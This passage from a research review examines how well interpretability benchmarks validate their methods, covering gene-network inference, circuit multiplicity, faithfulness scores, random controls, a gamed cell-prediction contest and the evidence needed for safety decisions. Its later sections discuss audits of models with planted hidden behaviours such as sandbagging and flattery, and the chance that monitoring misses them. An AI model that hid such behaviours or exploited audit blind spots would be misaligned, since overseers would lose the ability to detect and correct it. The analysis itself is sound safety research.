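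In the example above, d is 1 and two networks fit. For a chain of ten genes, the largest network has 45 arrows and the smallest has 9, which leaves 36 undecided arrows and about 69 billion possible networks. Double knockouts narrow the range, but Ud-Dean and Gunawan found that even perfect knockout data rarely determined a network completely unless it had very few connections. Single knockouts also can't reveal the order of genes in a feedback loop, because all the genes in the loop lie downstream of one another.

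Siegenthaler and Gunawan applied this analysis to DREAM4's five 100-gene networks. They cut each team's list at the true number of connections, then looked for real connections that all 19 submissions had missed.

| Network | Real connections | Share non-inferable | Missed by every team | Share of these non-inferable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 176 | 47% | 32 | 56% |
| 2 | 249 | 76% | 78 | 83% |
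| 3 | 195 | 82% | 50 | 86% |
| 4 | 211 | 82% | 61 | 75% |
| 5 | 193 | 69% | 65 | 58% |

Between 56% and 86% of the connections that every team missed were non-inferable. Siegenthaler and Gunawan conclude that nobody should expect any method or combination of methods to predict these accurately. But their figures give some reason to doubt that the teams missed these connections because they were non-inferable. Across the five networks, 28% of the non-inferable connections and 27% of the inferable ones were missed by every team.

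A likely explanation is that the analysis considers only whether a gene changed, while the contestants could also see by how much. Schaffter and colleagues had suggested that indirect effects are nearly always weaker than direct ones, so the size of a change is a useful clue. The contestants also had time series, which the analysis leaves out. Siegenthaler and Gunawan acknowledge that their estimate of what the data could reveal is pessimistic.

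Their argument is stronger for false connections. About 60% of the false connections that the better methods reported were non-inferable, compared with about 20% for the poorer methods. Only about 12% of all absent connections are non-inferable, so the better methods' mistakes were concentrated in this small group. Each of these mistakes links a gene to another that it controls indirectly. Ordinary scoring penalizes this as much as linking two unrelated genes.

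When Siegenthaler and Gunawan left non-inferable connections out of the scoring, the best and worst teams kept their places. The 100-gene ranking changed little, with a rank correlation of 0.92 between old and new. The 10-gene ranking changed more, with a correlation of 0.69, and the teams that had come seventh and ninth fell to 20th and 25th.

### Small networks with thousands of explanations

Interpretability researchers have less trouble telling direct connections from indirect ones, but they have difficulty identifying which quantities a network's components represent, because the components aren't labeled.

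In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked every possible explanation of a network to see how many pass the usual tests. This is feasible only for tiny networks. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true.

They first searched for circuits by removing parts of the network in every possible combination, and found 85 that still gave the right answer every time. They then tried to label each neuron in these circuits with a logic gate. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are false, 1 when one is true and 2 when both are true. The neuron computes OR if activations of 1 and above count as "true", and AND if only 2 counts. The researchers kept every set of labels that was consistent from one layer to the next, which gave an average of about 536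 per circuit and 45,543 in total.

They also started from two algorithms that build XOR from simpler gates, and searched the network for groups of neurons that behaved like the intermediate gates under interchange interventions. Both algorithms passed this test perfectly, and there were 159 ways of placing them in the network. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the same point formally, that agreement under interventions doesn't establish where a network represents each variable.

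As Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations grew from 38 to 910,000 when they started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. These medians exclude networks for which they found no explanation. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates, presumably because the network had less spare capacity.

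These totals overstate how many substantially different explanations there are. The search counts a circuit separately even if it only adds a superfluous neuron to another circuit, and XOR has only four possible inputs apart from a little noise, so the tests are easy to pass. The two algorithms are harder to dismiss. If both can score perfectly on the same network, a perfect score doesn't prove that the network runs either of them.

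Nobody can list all the circuits in a language model, but researchers have found alternative circuits there too. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can be faithful to the same task. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that, in three families of language models, alternative groups of neurons were common when the model was unsure and less common when it was confident. One might expect the opposite, since small differences between circuits are less likely to change a confident model's answer.

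It is unclear how much these alternatives matter. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), changing the input statistics produced different circuits for the same task in Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, but the circuits were functionally interchangeable. In *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), defensible choices in the analysis led to different circuits that were not functionally interchangeable. A scorer would therefore have to test whether two circuits are interchangeable.

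### Alignments that fit almost any algorithm

Méloux and colleagues matched variables to groups of neurons. Distributed alignment search (DAS) can also match them to directions that span several neurons or, in its extended versions, to nonlinear functions of the neurons. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly mild assumptions, unrestricted functions can align any network that solves a task with any algorithm that solves it, so passing the test is no evidence that the network uses a particular algorithm.

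The main assumptions are that every layer retains enough information to identify the exact input, and that for any required output, each layer has some activation that produces it. Roughly, the alignment function can then recover the input, compute whatever variable the algorithm needs, and select an activation that leads to the right answer. Arad and colleagues pointed out this risk in the nonlinear versions of DAS.

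Sutter and colleagues showed that this happens in practice. They looked for a variable that records the order of the names in the indirect object task. With nonlinear alignment functions, they found perfect agreement under interchange interventions in Pythia models with random weights, which can't do the task. With linear functions, agreement improved during training, roughly in step with the model's performance on the task.

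However, the perfect alignments failed on test sentences with names that hadn't appeared in training. The proof shows that a perfect alignment exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. Testing on new kinds of input is therefore a partial defence against such alignments.

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) reply that philosophers have met this problem before. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that almost any object implements almost any computation if the rules for matching physical states to computational ones are loose enough. Geiger and colleagues accept that a network implements an algorithm only relative to a class of permitted alignments. They are willing to say that a network implements an algorithm even under an unrestricted alignment, but they deny that this explains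 much.

On their account, a good explanation predicts what a system will do in new situations. Suppose a child can judge whether two shapes match, whether two faces match, and whether the two answers agree. If the child uses a general procedure, it should also work for arrows. An alignment tailored to the shapes and faces gives no reason to expect the child to succeed with arrows.

Geiger and colleagues think this partly justifies linear alignments, which have helped researchers predict how models handle unfamiliar versions of a task. They don't claim that linear alignments suit every system. Their reply is reasonable, but it means that an alignment's score under interventions is incomplete evidence until someone has also tested the alignment's predictions.

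Restricting alignments to linear ones doesn't remove the problem either. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding a neuron to a language model that records whether a sentence's subject is male or female, without connecting its output to anything, so the model's behaviour can't change. But a linear alignment can combine this neuron with the direction that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. Swapping the combined feature between sentences then makes it look as if the subject's gender determines whether the model writes "is" or "are". Sutter and colleagues found misleading features of this kind in Pythia-1B without adding a neuron.

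They also looked again for the carry variable in addition, which no method in MIB had convincingly found in Llama 3.1 8B. They used a slightly more flexible version of DAS that can stretch and skew two of the directions it finds. This worked well, and swapping the feature changed the tens digit as the hypothesis predicted.

Further tests suggested that the success was spurious. One direction separated sums with a carry from sums without one, and another, at right angles to it, moved the answer up or down by ten. The alignment had combined the two. Sutter and colleagues could also use the carry signal to shift the answer by amounts other than ten, which a real carry would never do. When they removed both directions, Llama's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Other components might have compensated, so this doesn't prove that the model ignores the directions, but together the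 results are convincing.

Compiled networks are useful for testing alignment methods because Tracr gives each variable its own dimensions. A scorer can therefore check both whether a method found those dimensions and whether its interventions had the right effect.

### Accurate predictions from the wrong circuit

If we choose between explanations by how well they predict, it matters what they have to predict. Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026) tested this in *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, using a simulated zebrafish larva that turns and swims in response to moving patterns. They knew its complete circuit, in which signals about visual motion pass from an early processing area to a later one, and then to neurons that control swimming.

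A language model wrote and revised programs to predict the activity of 36 units in this circuit over the next 256 milliseconds. The researchers used three patterns of motion to develop and test the programs, and held back a fourth pattern. The best program's error was almost ten times lower than that of standard forecasting methods on the three familiar patterns, but its accuracy dropped sharply on the fourth.

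The program also had the wrong mechanism. In the true circuit, the later area depends on input from the early one, but in the program the later area's units mostly influenced one another, so that area relied on their recent activity instead of what the fish was seeing.

The researchers then repeated the search with the wiring diagram as a hint, which showed which connections existed but not how strong they were. The best program from this search did much better on the fourth pattern and correctly identified which connections excite and which inhibit, as well as their relative strengths. Its error in measured connectivity was more than 30 times lower. Some of that improvement came directly from the hint, which ruled out the false connections in the earlier program, but the hint did not supply the signs or strengths.

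Leaving out an input can make the true circuit look wrong. When Lueckmann and colleagues gave the correct equations the circuit's past activity but not the visual input, the equations made worse predictions than a baseline that used average past activity. After they added the visual input, the error fell to the limit of the computer's numerical precision.

The study concerns models of recorded activity, not interpretability methods, and covers only one simulated circuit. But the failure closely resembles how the nonlinear alignments failed on new names after working perfectly on familiar ones. In both cases, a new kind of input revealed a flaw in an explanation that more data of the same kind would have supported.

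### Scoring against a set of equivalent mechanisms

If the available experiments can't distinguish between several mechanisms, scorers could accept any of them. Suppose the planted circuit consists of heads P and R, but the experiments can change P only together with a third head, Q. The results show that the output depends on R and on at least one of P and Q. The circuits P + R, Q + R and P + Q + R all fit these results, but R alone does not.

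The table compares three ways of scoring, using F1, where 1 is perfect.

| Method's answer | Compared with the planted circuit | Leaving P and Q out of the scoring | Compared with the closest circuit that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| P + R | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Q + R | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| P + Q + R | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| R | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

Treating the planted circuit as the only right answer gives R alone a higher score than Q + R, even though R alone contradicts the evidence and Q + R fits it. Leaving the disputed heads out of the scoring, much as Siegenthaler and Gunawan left out disputed connections, gives every answer full marks, including R alone. Comparing each answer with the closest acceptable circuit penalizes only the wrong answer.

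Under this approach, a benchmark's makers would have to state which inputs and interventions they allow, because these determine which circuits count as equivalent. Better experiments would leave fewer equivalent circuits. In the example, changing P alone would show whether it matters. Methods could also report a range of circuits instead of a single one, as Ud-Dean and Gunawan's method does, and scorers could penalize ranges that are wrong or unnecessarily wide.

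When a method's answer differs from the key, scorers could test it the same way they validated the planted circuit, and count the difference as an error only if the answer fails. They then wouldn't need to list every equivalent circuit, which would be impossible for most networks. However, a wrong circuit may pass those tests, which is the problem answer keys were supposed to solve. The tests should therefore include interventions and kinds of input that the method didn't use to find its answer.

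Even if an evaluation accepts equivalent answers, missing a mechanism that the network uses should count as an error. If a network has two working routes to the same output, either may be enough to produce it, but a full description includes both, so the answer key should require both rather than accept either one. Someone who disables one route needs to know that the other exists. Disabling each route separately and then both together can reveal this redundancy.

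Scorers would also have to choose a level of detail. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that one circuit can have several valid interpretations at different levels of abstraction. For sparse autoencoders, the appropriate level may be coarser than a single feature. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that separately trained autoencoders can learn different individual features that occupy the same subspaces.

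For methods that search for variables, the benchmark would need to specify in advance which alignments are permitted, because nearly every algorithm would count as equivalent if any alignment were allowed. It could also include algorithms that a compiled network is known not to run, to check that a method rejects them.

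## Whether the scores measure recovery of the mechanism

Researchers mostly judge circuits in ordinary trained models by their faithfulness. Some methods also use faithfulness to decide which connections to keep during the search. If the score is sometimes higher for the wrong circuit, a better search won't help, because the method may find a better circuit and then reject it.

### How ablation changes a circuit's inputs

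Researchers measure faithfulness by ablating every connection outside the circuit and comparing the output with the full model's. They can replace the values on those connections with zeros, averages or values from another prompt (resampling).

MIB compares the scores of a right and a wrong answer. Geng and colleagues mainly used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities of all possible outputs. If the full model gives output y the probability p(y) and the circuit gives it q(y), the divergence is

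D = Σ p(y) log( p(y) / q(y) )

summed over all outputs. It is zero if the two agree exactly. The faithfulness score is minus the average divergence over many prompts, so higher is better.

Ablating everything outside a circuit can remove signals that components inside it depend on. Suppose a component outputs max(0, a + b − 1), where a comes from inside the circuit and is 1 or 0 depending on the right answer, and b comes from outside and is always 1. In the full model, the component outputs a. Zero ablation sets b to 0, so the component always outputs 0. A circuit that contains the real mechanism then fails, and one that uses a backup route could score higher. Replacing b with its average or a resampled value would leave it at 1 and avoid the problem, but these methods can cause the same trouble if b varies from prompt to prompt.

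Geng and colleagues call this context distortion, and they tested how often it might lead researchers to choose the wrong circuit.

### Worse circuits with better scores

To judge which of two circuits was actually better, they used a second measure: the share of new prompts on which a circuit gives the same answer as the full model when values outside the circuit are resampled. In one task, completing a range of years, they counted valid answers instead. A pair is misranked if the circuit that does better on this measure has the lower faithfulness. They compared only circuits of equal size, since a larger circuit would usually preserve more behaviour.

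In the first experiment, Geng and colleagues edited known circuits directly, without using a discovery method. They removed some of the connections or attention heads and added the same number from elsewhere in the model. They did this for ten InterpBench models and for four tasks in pretrained language models, where the circuits came from published analyses. With resampling, the score misranked 4.4% to 7.8% of pairs of edited circuits in the four language-model tasks.

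Zero ablation was much worse. In the task about years, it misranked 53.4% of pairs, and the circuits it wrongly ranked higher did 25.5 percentage points worse on average. In one InterpBench model, it misranked the planted circuit against an edited one in 71.7% of comparisons, and the circuits it wrongly ranked higher did 61 points worse on average. This is strong evidence against using zero ablation to choose between circuits.

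They then ran each of four discovery methods 30 times on every task and compared the circuits each method returned. The table gives the share of circuit pairs misranked in the four language-model tasks. The last column shows how much worse the preferred circuit was on the yardstick, averaged over the pairs misranked with resampling.

| Method | Resampling | Averages | Zero | Average loss with resampling |
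|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% | 1.8 points |
| EAP with integrated gradients | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% | 1.1 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% | 0.9 points |
| Subnetwork probing, connections | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% | 2.0 points |

Changing the score didn't solve the problem. In 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons (8.5%), the worse circuit did better on the KL score and also on two scores based on the gap between right and wrong answers.

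The resampling figures, from 13.2% to 24.4%, are less worrying than they look. Geng and colleagues tested each circuit on 100 new prompts with three sets of replacement values, so in a task with one answer per prompt, a one-point loss is three answers out of 300. Some of these pairs probably differ only by chance. EAP with integrated gradients may have the highest rate partly because its circuits are so similar in quality. They averaged 98.1% on the indirect object task and 99.7% on the task about years, which leaves little room for differences between them.

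The yardstick also uses resampling, so it gives the circuit the same kind of distorted inputs as the score does, and some of the disagreement must come from elsewhere. One source is that the KL score compares probabilities while the yardstick compares answers. Suppose the full model gives two names probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45. A circuit that gives them 0.90 and 0.10 picks the same name as the model, but its divergence is 0.41. The divergence is only 0.02 for a circuit that gives them 0.45 and 0.55, even though it picks the other name. It isn't obvious that the first circuit is closer to the model's mechanism.

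To test whether context distortion was responsible, Geng and colleagues selected 100 misranked pairs in which the yardstick gap was at least half a point and the misranking appeared on two separate sets of prompts. They kept both circuits the same but restored the original values of some connections outside them, trying up to 50 selections of connections for each pair. In 96 of the 100 pairs, at least one selection corrected the ranking on both sets of prompts. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the available groups of connections was enough.

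This shows that a small change in context can reverse a ranking. It is weaker evidence that the original values are the right context, because a close ranking has many chances to flip in 50 attempts. Restoring signals in correctly ranked pairs would show how often the same procedure makes the ranking wrong. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a restored signal may supply information the circuit could not have computed itself, so they don't propose restoration as a new way to score circuits.

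"Validating Interpretability Methods on Models with Known Mechanisms" scores circuits by faithfulness, which tests only one requirement of recovery, since a circuit can match the model's answers without containing its mechanism. A more direct test would compare a circuit's faithfulness with the proportion of planted connections it contains. InterpBench would allow this comparison, which would help explain why faithfulness and recovery of the known circuit disagreed sharply for one method in MIB.

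### What counts as the same circuit

Even the size of a known circuit depends on how researchers write it down. InterpBench records which components belong to a planted circuit. When Geng and colleagues copied the connections listed for one model, they got a circuit of 30 connections. To reproduce what the planted components do when InterpBench runs them, they had to keep every connection leading out of those components, for a total of 587. A method that returned one version would look very inaccurate if scored against the other.

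Comparisons between circuits are also sensitive to such choices. Sheng and Fu (2026) showed this in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, using models trained to write steps of simple proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. Some tasks, such as proving "p and q" from p and q, need one proof rule, while others combine several. Sheng and Fu generated the proofs from fixed rules but randomised the names and added irrelevant premises, so a difference between two circuits was unlikely to come from a change in the task.

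Sheng and Fu asked whether an ordinary model and one with 75% of its weights held at zero use the same circuit. The overlap was low when they compared groups of connections, sometimes close to what random selection would give, but much higher when they compared the ten highest-scoring attention heads. However, many heads had equal scores, and the software broke ties in the same way for both models. If the same 30 heads tie for the highest score in both models and the software always takes the first ten in numerical order, the models will appear to share ten heads even if those ten are no different from the other 20. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, the overlap in heads fell sharply.

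Other claims held up better. Sheng and Fu took models with different training before reinforcement learning and ranked them by circuit size. For the most compact type of circuit, the ranking stayed the same when they repeated the extraction. They also identified components that a model used for combined proofs but not for the single rules involved. Ablating these components in a sparse model made it worse at combined proofs but largely preserved its accuracy on single rules. This is better evidence for a claim about mechanism than an overlap figure, because the ablation tested a prediction that could have failed.

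Sheng and Fu recommend that researchers state which type of circuit they extracted, how they selected it and how they compared it with others. For example, Li and Subramani found low overlap between the components that different discovery methods identify, but the overlap between connections might be different.

### Controls with nothing to find

A score is easier to interpret next to one from a system that lacks the mechanism. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends running the same analysis on a trained network and on copies with random weights, then counting how many of the copies score at least as well. If k out of B copies do, the p-value is

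p = (k + 1) / (B + 1)

If none of the 20 copies matches the trained network, p is 1/21, or just under 0.05. If one does, p is 2/21, or about 0.10.

Besides using random weights, researchers can randomise a single block of the network to see whether the finding depends on what that block learned, shuffle the labels to see whether the method would detect a meaningless concept, or use a partly trained version of the model. Many of these controls take little compute even for large models, because they need no retraining and some need at most one run of the network.

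The choice of control affects the conclusion. Heap and colleagues, who found that sparse autoencoders score similarly on trained and random language models, made random models in several ways. Models whose random weights had the same mean and variance as the trained weights resembled the trained model more closely than the same model did before training. When they instead kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random code every time it appeared, the interpretability score fell almost to chance. The score therefore probably depends on the structure of the text, which even a random network passes on to its later layers.

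Heap and colleagues point out that an autoencoder that finds features in a random network may be describing that network correctly. It would be a mistake, though, to treat the score as evidence of something the model learned. To check whether similar features in different models reflect learning, *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) also compares a trained Pythia model with a randomised copy as a control, and finds only a little similarity.

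Korznikov and colleagues randomised the autoencoder instead of the model. In one version, they fixed the dictionary's directions at random values. In another, they did the same to the weights that determine which inputs activate each entry. A third let each direction move but kept its cosine similarity with its random starting point at 0.8 or above. These constrained autoencoders scored 0.69 for detecting concepts with a few entries, where ordinary ones scored 0.72, and 0.73 for making targeted changes to the model's knowledge, where ordinary ones scored 0.72. The second result is more surprising because it comes from an intervention, which researchers usually trust more than a correlation.

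However, the third version still leaves considerable room for learning. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a similarity of 0.6 to a real feature at right angles to that starting point. Good scores from this version therefore don't prove that the tests reward random directions. The fully fixed versions are a cleaner control.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* acknowledges that passing such a control is a low bar. But it argues that practical benchmarks need these controls as much as other tests do, because a method can look useful on a task without finding anything the model learned.

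### A simple baseline for gene networks

Random controls don't test whether a simpler property of the data explains a result. Biologists found a clear example when they applied interpretability methods to Geneformer and scGPT, transformers trained on gene activity in millions of cells. The models' attention heads link genes much as a language model's heads link words, and researchers have interpreted these links as a gene regulatory network.

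*Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) checked whether the links predict which genes respond when experimenters suppress a particular gene. On 280 such experiments in a human leukaemia cell line, Geneformer's attention had an AUROC of 0.704. This is well above chance, and someone who saw only that figure might conclude that the model had learned how genes regulate one another.

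Simple correlation between genes did equally well, at 0.703. Three even simpler measures scored between 0.81 and 0.88 in a closely related test: how much a gene's activity varies, its average activity, and how often the instrument fails to detect it. None of these three depends on which gene the experimenters suppressed. They work because some genes are likely to respond, or to respond measurably, to almost anything.

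Kendiukhov then combined the three measures in one model, which reached an AUROC of 0.895. Adding the attention scores lowered the AUROC by 0.0004. With almost 560,000 pairs of genes, the test could have detected an improvement as small as 0.005, so any information attention contains about regulation added nothing useful to this prediction.

Another check compared the method with random networks in which each gene kept its number of connections. Against a database of known regulatory links, the method had an AUROC of 0.76 and the random networks reached 0.69. Most of the method's apparent success therefore reflected how many targets each regulator has rather than which genes those targets are.

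Finally, Kendiukhov ranked Geneformer's 324 attention heads by how well they matched the database, and ablated the best ones. Removing the top 50 lowered the score from 0.704 to 0.701, which was not a significant change, while removing 20 random heads lowered it to 0.697. He concludes that the "regulatory" heads matter less than random ones. Both changes are tiny, so it is safer to conclude that no small group of heads is responsible for the prediction. He also checked that the ablations substantially changed the model's internal activity, so the lack of effect can't be explained by ablations that barely altered the model.

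Attention may still contain regulatory information. Predicting which genes respond is different from identifying direct regulation, and in retinal cells attention scored higher than correlation (0.748 against 0.658), though variance alone scored 0.866. A comparable check for circuit discovery would rank a transformer's components by how much their activations vary, without any intervention, and measure how well that ranking recovers InterpBench's planted circuits.

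*A Path Already Walked*, a 2026 position paper, argues that interpretability researchers should borrow such controls from network neuroscience, which has spent two decades developing them. The paper reports no experiments on transformers, so it is still unclear which controls transfer well.

### Researchers who test their own methods

Most comparisons of interpretability methods appear in papers that introduce one of the methods. Raquel Norel and colleagues, who worked on the DREAM contests, named the resulting bias the self-assessment trap in 2011. The bias can arise without dishonesty because researchers know their own method best, spend more time adjusting it, and are more likely to publish if it wins.

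Tuning a method is enough to inflate its score. Suppose a researcher tries 20 equally good settings, and each measured score varies by chance with a standard deviation of 0.02. On average, the highest of the 20 scores will be about 0.037 above the true value. The score of a rival method run once with its default settings is not inflated this way. The same inflation occurs when many teams submit repeatedly to a public benchmark, even if each team reports its results honestly.

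Testing the chosen setting on new data removes this bonus. DREAM went further by hiding the networks from the teams and the methods from the scorers, and MIB keeps a private set of prompts. But hiding data can't correct a score that rewards the wrong thing, as a recent biology contest showed.

### The Virtual Cell Challenge

In 2025, the Arc Institute launched a contest to predict how human stem cells respond when experimenters suppress a gene. BiopharmaTrend (2025) reported that teams would receive data on 150 suppressed genes, with another 50 used for the public leaderboard and a further 100 held back for the final test. The contest tested prediction, so a team could win without identifying any regulatory connections.

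The organisers used three measures. One checked whether a model named the right genes as more or less active, and another measured the average error across all genes. The third, the perturbation discrimination score, checked whether a prediction for one suppressed gene was closer to the true result for that gene than to the results for others. If r of the other N − 1 results are closer, the score is

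1 − r / (N − 1)

so guessing gives about 0.5.

According to Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up*, almost every model had a worse average error than a simple baseline, and the rules didn't penalize a model for how much worse it did. Teams could therefore soon ignore the average error and concentrate on the other two scores.

This made it easier to exploit a quirk of the discrimination score. Suppose suppressing gene A changes two other genes by (4, 0), suppressing gene B changes them by (0, 1), and a model predicts (1, 0) for gene A. The contest measured distance by adding up the absolute differences, so the prediction is 3 away from gene A's true effect and 2 away from gene B's, and it fails. Multiplying the prediction by ten gives (10, 0), which is 6 away from gene A's effect and 11 away from gene B's. The prediction now passes, although its error has doubled.

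Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Distance Metrics and Scaling on the Perturbation Discrimination Score*, explain why this works. For ordinary straight-line distance, let p be the prediction, t the right answer, u a wrong one and c the number by which the team multiplies p. Then

|cp − t|² − |cp − u|² = |t|² − |u|² − 2c(p·t − p·u)

As c grows, the last term outweighs the others, so the lengths of t and u by themselves matter less and the direction of the prediction matters more. The contest's distance behaves similarly, but it comes to depend mainly on whether the prediction has the right signs for the genes that change most.

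Liu and colleagues also used results from another cell line as predictions for the stem cells. These scored only slightly above 0.5 with the contest's distance, but close to 0.8 with a measure of direction alone. They argue that enlarging predictions follows from geometry and is not a way of "hacking" the score. They had a stake in this, since they came third with a method that scaled its predictions. Their mathematics is right, and they have good reason to value direction, because the measured size of an effect depends heavily on how researchers process the data. But a score that improves when a prediction gets less accurate doesn't measure what most people would assume. Liu and colleagues suggest scoring direction alone or fixing the length of every prediction.

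Participants disagreed about how much damage this did. *Arc Virtual Cell Challenge part 2* (2025), a blog post from the last weeks of the contest, reports that simple transformations multiplied some scores, and that transformed random data sometimes beat the top models. The Arc Institute maintains that teams still needed real biological signal to reach the top. Turbine's *How did we get a regression model to the top* (2025) reports that a simple regression model from 1970 led the leaderboard for a while and finished 15th. In *14th place in the Arc Virtual Cell Challenge*, another team complains of a lack of robust and biologically meaningful measures.

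The organisers decided that changing the rules during the contest would be unfair. They added a separate prize for the best average rank on seven measures, and a different team won it. Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) says that narrow scoring "invites optimization against the metric rather than the biology". For the second contest, the organisers used six measures and six new cell lines, three of which they held back for the final test.

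Even with more measures, the order of third and fourth place in the ranking may not reflect the quality of the models' predictions. According to 网易's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026), a Chinese-language report on the results, the winner scored 0.4399 and the runner-up 0.3348, while only about 0.002 separated third place from fourth. The models had to produce data for individual cells, and changing how they generated these cells could move a score by 0.004 even when the predicted average stayed the same. The winner's lead is much too large for this to explain.

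### Safeguards in interpretability benchmarks

Interpretability benchmarks have adopted some of these protections. MIB reports scores for random circuits and uses separate measures for separate aims. Researchers have also begun to check autoencoder benchmarks with deliberately spoiled autoencoders.

In auditing games, the investigators don't know what the experimenters planted, and the sandbagging game also included harmless models. The agent in AuditBench isn't told what was planted either, but people developing new tools for the benchmark can read its list of 14 behaviours, so they could unintentionally tune a tool to find them.

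InterpBench is more exposed to overfitting because its planted circuits are public, so developers can check a new method against them as often as they like. DREAM kept the answers secret when it tested methods on gene networks, but none of these benchmarks gives entrants a network whose circuit only the organizers know.

Organisers could do this by training new models to follow unpublished designs and adding a few random networks in which a method should find nothing. They would need to discard the many models that fail to learn their design. Entrants would submit their ranked connections once, and the organisers could score them on both faithfulness and recovery of the planted circuit. This would also show how often the more faithful of two circuits has more of the right connections.

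## What evidence would justify a safety decision

A contest with secret circuits would measure how often a method is right, but the accuracy needed depends on what a developer does with the method's output.

Suppose a method points to a feature for flattery in a new model. An auditor can treat this as a lead and check it by talking to the model. A wrong lead wastes some time, so the method only has to help auditors find more problems per hour than they would without it. Even a high miss rate is acceptable, because auditors don't draw conclusions when the method finds nothing.

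A developer who counts a clean result as one reason to release a model is treating it as evidence that the model is safe. The result is weak evidence if the method usually finds nothing even in unsafe models. Its value also depends on whether the method catches problems that the developer's other tests miss.

An interpretability method needs the strongest evidence when a clean result would replace another safeguard. For example, a developer might stop monitoring what a model does because an inspection of its internals found no harmful aim. The developer would need strong evidence that the inspection finds the problems that only monitoring used to catch, since nothing else would catch them.

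### What a perfect score proves

A method that finds every planted behaviour in a test may still have a miss rate above zero, because it may have been lucky. If it misses a share p of such cases, and the cases are independent, its chance of finding all n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Independent cases, all found | Upper bound on the miss rate |
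|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 14 | 19% |
| 29 | 9.8% |
| 56 | 5.2% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

One failure makes a large difference. A method that finds 13 cases out of 14 could have a miss rate of about 30%.

AuditBench has 56 models but only 14 behaviours, each planted in four ways. A method that finds flattery in one of the flattering models will probably find it in the other three, because they give similar clues. Four successes on one behaviour are therefore weaker evidence than successes on four different behaviours. A rough correction is to divide the number of models by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of models per behaviour and ρ is the correlation between their results. If ρ is 0.5, the 56 models count as about 22 independent ones, and a perfect score gives a 95% upper bound of about 12.5% on the method's miss rate. If ρ is 1, they count as 14, one for each behaviour.

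Tuning further reduces the number of behaviours available for testing. Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools on 12 of the models, which covered six of the 14 behaviours, leaving eight for a fresh test. Even if a tool found all eight, that would only show that its miss rate is below 31%, and no tool came close to a perfect score.

The calculation also assumes that the planted cases are a random sample of the problems an auditor worries about, but they aren't, because researchers plant behaviours they can think of and know how to train. More cases of the same kind lower the bound but don't make it apply to behaviours that arise in other ways. The methods tested in DREAM5 did much worse on yeast than on simulated genes, and a larger simulation of the same kind would not have revealed this.

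### From a miss rate to the chance of a problem

To use a clean result, a developer also needs the false alarm rate and an estimate of how likely a problem was before the test. Suppose 5% of models have a hidden problem, and a method has a miss rate of 20% and a false alarm rate of 10%. Out of 1,000 models, it would give these results:

| | Clean result | Alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden problem | 10 | 40 | 50 |
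| No hidden problem | 855 | 95 | 950 |
| Total | 865 | 135 | 1,000 |

A clean result lowers the chance of a problem from 5% to about 1.2% (10 in 865). An alarm raises it to about 30% (40 in 135). Most alarms are false, so an alarm is a good reason to investigate but not enough to conclude that the model is dangerous.

The 20% miss rate in this example is about the highest consistent with a perfect score on 14 independent cases. If the method missed 60% of natural problems, 30 of the 50 bad models would pass, and a clean result would leave a 3.4% chance of a problem, not much lower than the 5% the developer started with. A 60% miss rate is not especially pessimistic, since AuditBench's agent failed more often than that on the hardest group of models.

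Nobody knows the right starting figure for a new model, and people disagree about it widely. A developer can avoid the dispute by reporting how much a clean result changes the odds:

odds after = odds before × miss rate / (1 − false alarm rate)

The multiplier is 0.22 at a miss rate of 20% and 0.67 at a miss rate of 60%. Readers can apply it to their own estimate.

When a developer has several tests, the overlap between their failures matters as much as their individual miss rates. Suppose a behavioural audit with the error rates in the table has already lowered the chance of a problem to 1.2%. A clean result from a white-box method with the same error rates would lower it to about 0.26% if the two tests failed independently. If the white-box method missed exactly the problems that the audit missed, its clean result would not lower the chance any further. Evaluators should therefore run both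 tests on the same planted models and report how many of the audit's misses the second method finds. A method that does worse overall can still be valuable if it finds problems the other misses. AuditBench's agent had a lower overall success rate with Petri's transcripts than with chat alone, but it found the habit of deferring to users in 41 of 64 investigations with the transcripts, compared with 17 with chat alone.

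Replacing a safeguard is harder to justify. Two independent tests that each miss 20% of problems together miss only 4%, so if the developer drops one, five times as many problems get through. To drop the behavioural audit without missing more problems, the developer would need a white-box method that misses no more than 4% by itself, and demonstrating that would take a perfect score on 74 independent cases.

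### How engineers approve a crack inspection

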